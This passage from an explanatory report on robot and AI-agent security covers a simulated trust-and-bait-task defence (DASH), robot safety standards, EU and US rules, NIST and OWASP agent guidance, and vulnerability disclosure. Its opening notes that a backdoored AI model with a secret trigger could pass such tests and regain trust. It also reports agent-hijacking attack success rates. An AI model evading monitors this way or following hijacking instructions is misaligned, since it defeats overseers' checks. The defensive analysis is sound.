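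A team with no defences is also a weak baseline. Wan and colleagues tested a more useful one, a version of DASH that shares information and tracks trust but acts on low trust immediately, without a bait task. With the most vulnerable members, this version succeeded in about 60% of missions, so the bait tasks seem to account for roughly 20 percentage points of the improvement. In that test, DASH cost about 50% more to run than the other systems, and about 65% of its vehicles were still compromised.

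The simulation also makes the attacker's job harder than it might be in practice. It assumes that nobody can tamper with the command centre and that a bait task looks just like a real one. An attacker who could recognise the bait would answer it correctly. An AI model with a backdoor that responds only to a secret trigger would also answer correctly, because an ordinary test picture would not contain the trigger. Passing the test would restore the model's trust score to 1 and make the next test less likely.

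The human analyst was simulated too, so DASH provides no evidence about how real people would react to secret tests. Wan and colleagues plan to study the effect on trust within the team. One danger is that an honest mistake looks the same as sabotage. If an analyst misjudges 2% of pictures (an invented figure) and takes 50 tests, the chance of failing at least one is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

Under DASH's rules, one wrong answer can lead to immediate replacement. A real team would need to repeat the test or look for other evidence before treating a colleague as an enemy agent.

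## What do standards and laws require?

People who work with a robot usually can't inspect or repair its software, so their protection depends partly on what the law requires of its maker. In the European Union, makers have had to report attacks on their connected products since September 2026, but most of their duties to prevent and repair flaws start in 2027. The United States has instead restricted new foreign-made mobile robots. For AI agents, the guidance from NIST and the non-profit OWASP is voluntary.

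### What ISO 10218 asks

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots, including cobots. Standards aren't laws, but customers often insist on them, and following one can help a robot maker show that it has met the law. The 2025 edition adds cybersecurity "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety", according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. It therefore covers an attack that could make a robot arm hit someone, but not the theft of a factory's designs.

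The new edition of ISO 10218 requires a cybersecurity risk assessment, according to an ELE Times article by someone involved in the revision. It refers to IEC TS 63074, a specification on how attacks can affect a machine's safety functions. That specification relies in turn on IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems. The writer would have liked ISO 10218 to put more emphasis on IEC 62443.

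IEC 62443 defines security levels by how capable an attacker the system should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 covers attackers with specialist skills and extensive resources. Equipment with similar security needs is grouped into a zone, and connections between zones are controlled. In the spot-welding cell, the safety controller might need level 3, while level 1 might be enough for a screen that shows the number of finished parts. The series also requires that security measures not block essential functions, such as an emergency stop.

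The work falls to three parties:

| Who | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Designs a safe robot and explains its limits (ISO 10218, part 1) | Develops the software securely and repairs reported flaws |
| Installer | Assesses the whole cell, including the tool and the layout (part 2) | Separates networks, removes default passwords, closes unused connections |
| Employer | Keeps the cell safe under workplace law and trains staff | Controls access, installs updates, plans for an attack |

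The installer has a large share of the responsibility because ISO's *Robotics* (2025) treats the robot as an incomplete machine. The robot's maker may not know whether the arm will hold a knife or a soft gripper. An employer who later connects the robot cell to the internet may invalidate the installer's assumptions, and should have the risks assessed again.

The standard excludes household, medical and military robots, and service robots in places open to the public. It therefore sets no requirements for makers of robot vacuums or surgical robots.

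### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation is a law that applies from 20 January 2027. Its section on "protection against corruption" covers both accidental and deliberate tampering. Connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard. The maker must protect the software and data that keep the machine safe, and the machine must be able to show which safety software it is running. It must also record evidence of any change to that software or its settings.

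A separate section requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a dangerous situation. Records of changes to the safety software must remain available for five years.

IOActive's attack on a simulated cobot changed its safety limits over the network. Under the new rules, the maker would have to protect those limits, and the arm would have to record the change. The record could help investigators after an accident, but it wouldn't prevent one. An attacker with full control of the arm might also delete the record, unless the maker stores it where the main controller cannot alter it.

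Machine builders have asked for the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity rules to be delayed until 11 December 2027, when most of the Cyber Resilience Act starts to apply, as IBF Solutions explains. The EU did amend the regulation in July 2026, but to change how it deals with AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), published that August, still gives 20 January 2027 as the start date and mentions no delay for cybersecurity. A Northern Ireland Assembly document on the amendment gives the same date.

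The July amendment changes the rules for robots whose safety depends on AI, such as a cobot with a vision system that detects people. Their makers will follow the Machinery Regulation instead of the technical rules for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Until then, the general safety requirements apply, but EUROGIP notes that no harmonised standards for AI exist under the regulation yet.

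### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is also law and covers most hardware and software that connects to a network or another device, but not medical devices or products made only for defence. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), and the other duties for makers start on 11 December 2027.

From that later date, a maker may not sell a product with known flaws that an attacker could exploit. The default settings must be secure, and the maker must fix new flaws without delay and provide free security updates. The support period depends on how long people are likely to use the product. It must be at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter, according to the text on Springlex (2024). A cobot that a factory can expect to use for 12 years should therefore get more than five years of support.

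The reporting duties apply when a maker learns that someone is exploiting a flaw in its product. European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out three deadlines:

1. Within 24 hours, the maker sends an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours, it sends a full notification.
3. Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, it sends a final report.

A maker must also report severe security incidents and submit the final report within a month. Reports go through one online platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must also tell affected users.

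These three deadlines cover only the paperwork, so a company could meet them all and still take six months to fix a flaw. From December 2027, taking that long might break the separate duty to repair flaws without delay.

The law also counts a flaw as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration on their own robot doesn't qualify. The harassment of Ecovacs owners might not qualify either if the attackers only reused leaked passwords, though the company might still have had to report it as a severe incident.

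### One vacuum and one cobot

The rules for a product depend on when the maker first supplies that particular unit to the EU market. Take a robot vacuum with Wi-Fi and a cobot that connects to its factory's network by cable:

| First supplied in | Robot vacuum | Cobot |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Security rules for radio equipment, CRA reporting | Old Machinery Directive, CRA reporting |
| February 2027 | No change | Machinery Regulation, CRA reporting |
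| January 2028 | All CRA duties | Machinery Regulation, all CRA duties |

The Machinery Regulation leaves out household appliances that other EU product laws cover, so it doesn't apply to the vacuum. But since August 2025, a different EU law has required internet-connected radio equipment to protect networks and personal data.

Suppose the vacuum has the same flaw as Shark's, so that anyone with one machine's certificate can command the others. The fault is in the cloud rather than the machine, but the CRA still covers it because the law includes remote services that the maker provides and the product needs for one of its functions. In January 2028, the maker would have to repair the flaw even if no attacker had used it. It would have to send the 24-hour warning only if there was evidence of an attack.

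Suppose the cobot has a flaw like the one Universal Robots fixed in May 2026, which lets anyone on the factory's network run commands on its controller. The CRA requires the maker to fix the flaw and offer the update free of charge, but it doesn't require the employer to install it. Workplace safety law may. Installing a patch can affect the cell's safety approval. Under the Machinery Regulation, whoever makes a substantial change that the maker didn't plan for and that creates a new hazard takes on the maker's duties for that change. A security update that the maker planned for should not normally count as such a change.

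### Restrictions on foreign-made robots in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the CRA, but some narrower laws apply. Since 2023, makers of connected medical devices have had to show the Food and Drug Administration how they will find and fix security flaws. California has required reasonable security features in connected devices since 2020.

The largest federal measure on robots is binding and restricts them based on where they are made. On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves devices that emit radio waves, stopped approving new models of foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices". The FCC (2026) cited a government finding that foreign actors could use such robots for surveillance or take control of them remotely, and that relying on them makes American supply chains vulnerable.

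The FCC listing covers robots that move on the ground, work at a distance from their operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station. They must also have a sensor, a network connection and software that controls them. Fixed industrial arms and medical devices are exempt, according to Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). The robot vacuum is therefore covered. A cobot bolted to the floor isn't, though the same arm on a self-driving base probably would be.

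A robot counts as foreign-produced unless its maker builds it in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of the total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) points out that parts from allied countries don't count towards the threshold.

A maker can ask the Department of War for an exemption until January 1, 2028, but has to submit a plan to move production to the United States. According to *US-Saugroboter-Bann* (Schock, 2026), 13 robot makers had exemptions by the end of October. Only one of them, the American start-up Matic, makes vacuums.

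As a defence against hackers, the measure is badly targeted. The government's evidence included a 2026 flaw that exposed camera feeds and floor plans from thousands of household robots. Yet shops can keep selling models that the FCC approved earlier, whatever their security record, while a new foreign model needs an exemption even if it is well protected. An American-built robot could lack an ownership check, as the DJI vacuums did, and still get approval. The measure makes more sense against a foreign government that pressures a maker into misusing its own robots, since even perfect login checks wouldn't stop the company that runs the servers.

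The restriction could have made older robots less secure, because FCC rules bar changes to equipment on the restricted list, which Sidley notes would have included security patches. The same day, the FCC issued a waiver that allows such software updates until at least January 1, 2029. Hardware changes need separate permission, which the FCC first granted for a robot in October 2026, according to Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*.

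Congress is considering further restrictions, which remain proposals:

- The GUARD Act would have security agencies review humanoids and robot dogs from adversary countries. Any product they did not review within a year would automatically go on the FCC's list, according to House Select Committee on China's *Endorsements for the GUARD Act*.
- In July 2026, the House passed a defence bill with a narrower version, which tells the Pentagon to start deciding whether to ban Chinese robots nationwide. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing it with a Senate committee's version.
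- The American Security Robotics Act, which is aimed at the federal government's own use of such robots, went to a Senate committee in March 2026.

Supporters of restrictions on Chinese robots want Congress to act before the robots become common. Robbins (2026), speaking for the robotics and drone association AUVSI, told Congress that a restriction costs more when more machines are already in use. By the time the government restricted foreign drones, one Chinese maker accounted for 96% of those detected in American airspace. The association has American members who would gain from less competition, but its point about timing is sound. The point applies equally to security rules that cover robots from any country.

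### Advice on AI agents

NIST's main guide to managing AI risks is voluntary. Its most useful work on hijacked agents is probably a January 2025 experiment, in which its AI safety institute tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one, written for this model, 81%. The institute advised developers to keep updating their tests, allow repeated attempts, and report results separately for each kind of harm. The model is now old, but tests of newer defences also suggest that adapted attacks succeed more often. In January 2026, NIST asked companies and researchers for evidence on securing agents, and in February it announced an initiative to develop standards for them.

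OWASP, which publishes security advice for software developers, released a list of ten major risks for AI agents in December 2025. Experts ranked the risks by judgement rather than by counting attacks, and put hijacking of the agent's goal first. The list also includes misuse of tools, poisoned memory and exploitation of people's trust. OWASP advises developers to give an agent no more independence than its task requires.

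A company can ignore both bodies without breaking the law, unless a contract or another rule requires it to follow them. The CRA covers software products, so it may apply to an agent that people install on their own computers. It is less likely to apply to an agent that people use only through a website.

### When a maker does not answer

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, the maker fixes it, and the two publish the details on an agreed date. Owners get the fix before criminals learn the details, and the researcher gets credit. If the two sides can't agree or the maker doesn't reply, a coordinator such as INCIBE or the US agency CISA can step in.

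The process can stall because the maker controls the fix and may see little reason to hurry. Researchers therefore set deadlines. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes after 45 days, even without a fix, and Google's Project Zero team usually allows 90. For the Shark vacuum flaw, these deadlines would have expired on April 15 and May 30, 2026. The researcher waited longer, and the fix arrived roughly a week after publication. The timing suggests that publication helped bring about the fix, though one case can't prove it.

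Publishing a vulnerability doesn't always lead to a fix, and none has yet been reported for the Vision 60 robot dog. If a maker refuses outside research, as Hypershell did, researchers can't agree on a publication date with it.

If a maker doesn't respond to a report of a flaw, a coordinator can publish a warning and protective steps but withhold the attack method. This suits flaws that could injure someone, provided owners can act on the warning, for example by disconnecting the robot. It helps less if owners can't switch off the robot's own mobile-data connection. A disclosure deadline that works for a phone may also be too short for a cobot, which is harder to patch.

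From December 2027, the CRA will require makers to have a coordinated disclosure policy, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER II*. Companies that sell in the EU will find it hard to refuse all reports. But the CRA doesn't protect researchers from legal claims, and a maker with a policy can still respond slowly.

### Who should pay for better security?

The argument for stricter duties is that the market doesn't reward security well. Buyers can compare the suction of two robot vacuums but not their login checks, and a hacked robot may harm a guest or worker who didn't choose it. The recitals of the CRA, published by the Council of the EU, mention widespread flaws, inconsistent security updates and users who know too little to choose secure products. Only about half of the known robot-specific flaws have a confirmed fix, which supports the argument.

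Industry groups object mainly to the cost and the timing. CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) argues that manufacturers would face two rounds of compliance within a year, when security experts are scarce and standards are fragmented. It says small firms will need extra time to hire or train people. CECIMO represents machine-tool builders, who would bear these costs, but the two sets of requirements do take effect less than 11 months apart.

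Small makers also have fewer products over which to spread the cost. If compliance costs €200,000 (an invented figure), it adds €1 to each of 200,000 vacuums but €400 to each of 500 cobots. The CRA makes a small concession by exempting micro and small enterprises from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. The case for leniency would be stronger for certification and paperwork. It would be weaker for individual passwords and an address for reporting flaws, because these cost little and a small maker's robot can hurt someone as badly as a large maker's.

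Old machines are the largest gap in these rules. TÜV Nord's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* describes a strict cut-off, with machines that reach the market by 19 January 2027 following the old directive. The CRA requires makers to report attacks on older products too, but its repair and update duties apply to those products only if someone substantially modifies them. A cobot from 2018 may therefore work beside people into the 2030s without its maker having to provide security updates.

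Extending every duty to old machines would be unfair to makers that sold them under different rules, and impossible where the maker no longer exists or the hardware can't run newer software. Rules could reasonably require makers to announce when support ends and to publish advice on isolating the machine, so that employers know when they have to rely on a separate network and safety hardware. If new rules make replacements much more expensive, some factories may keep their old robots longer, which would delay the benefit of the rules.
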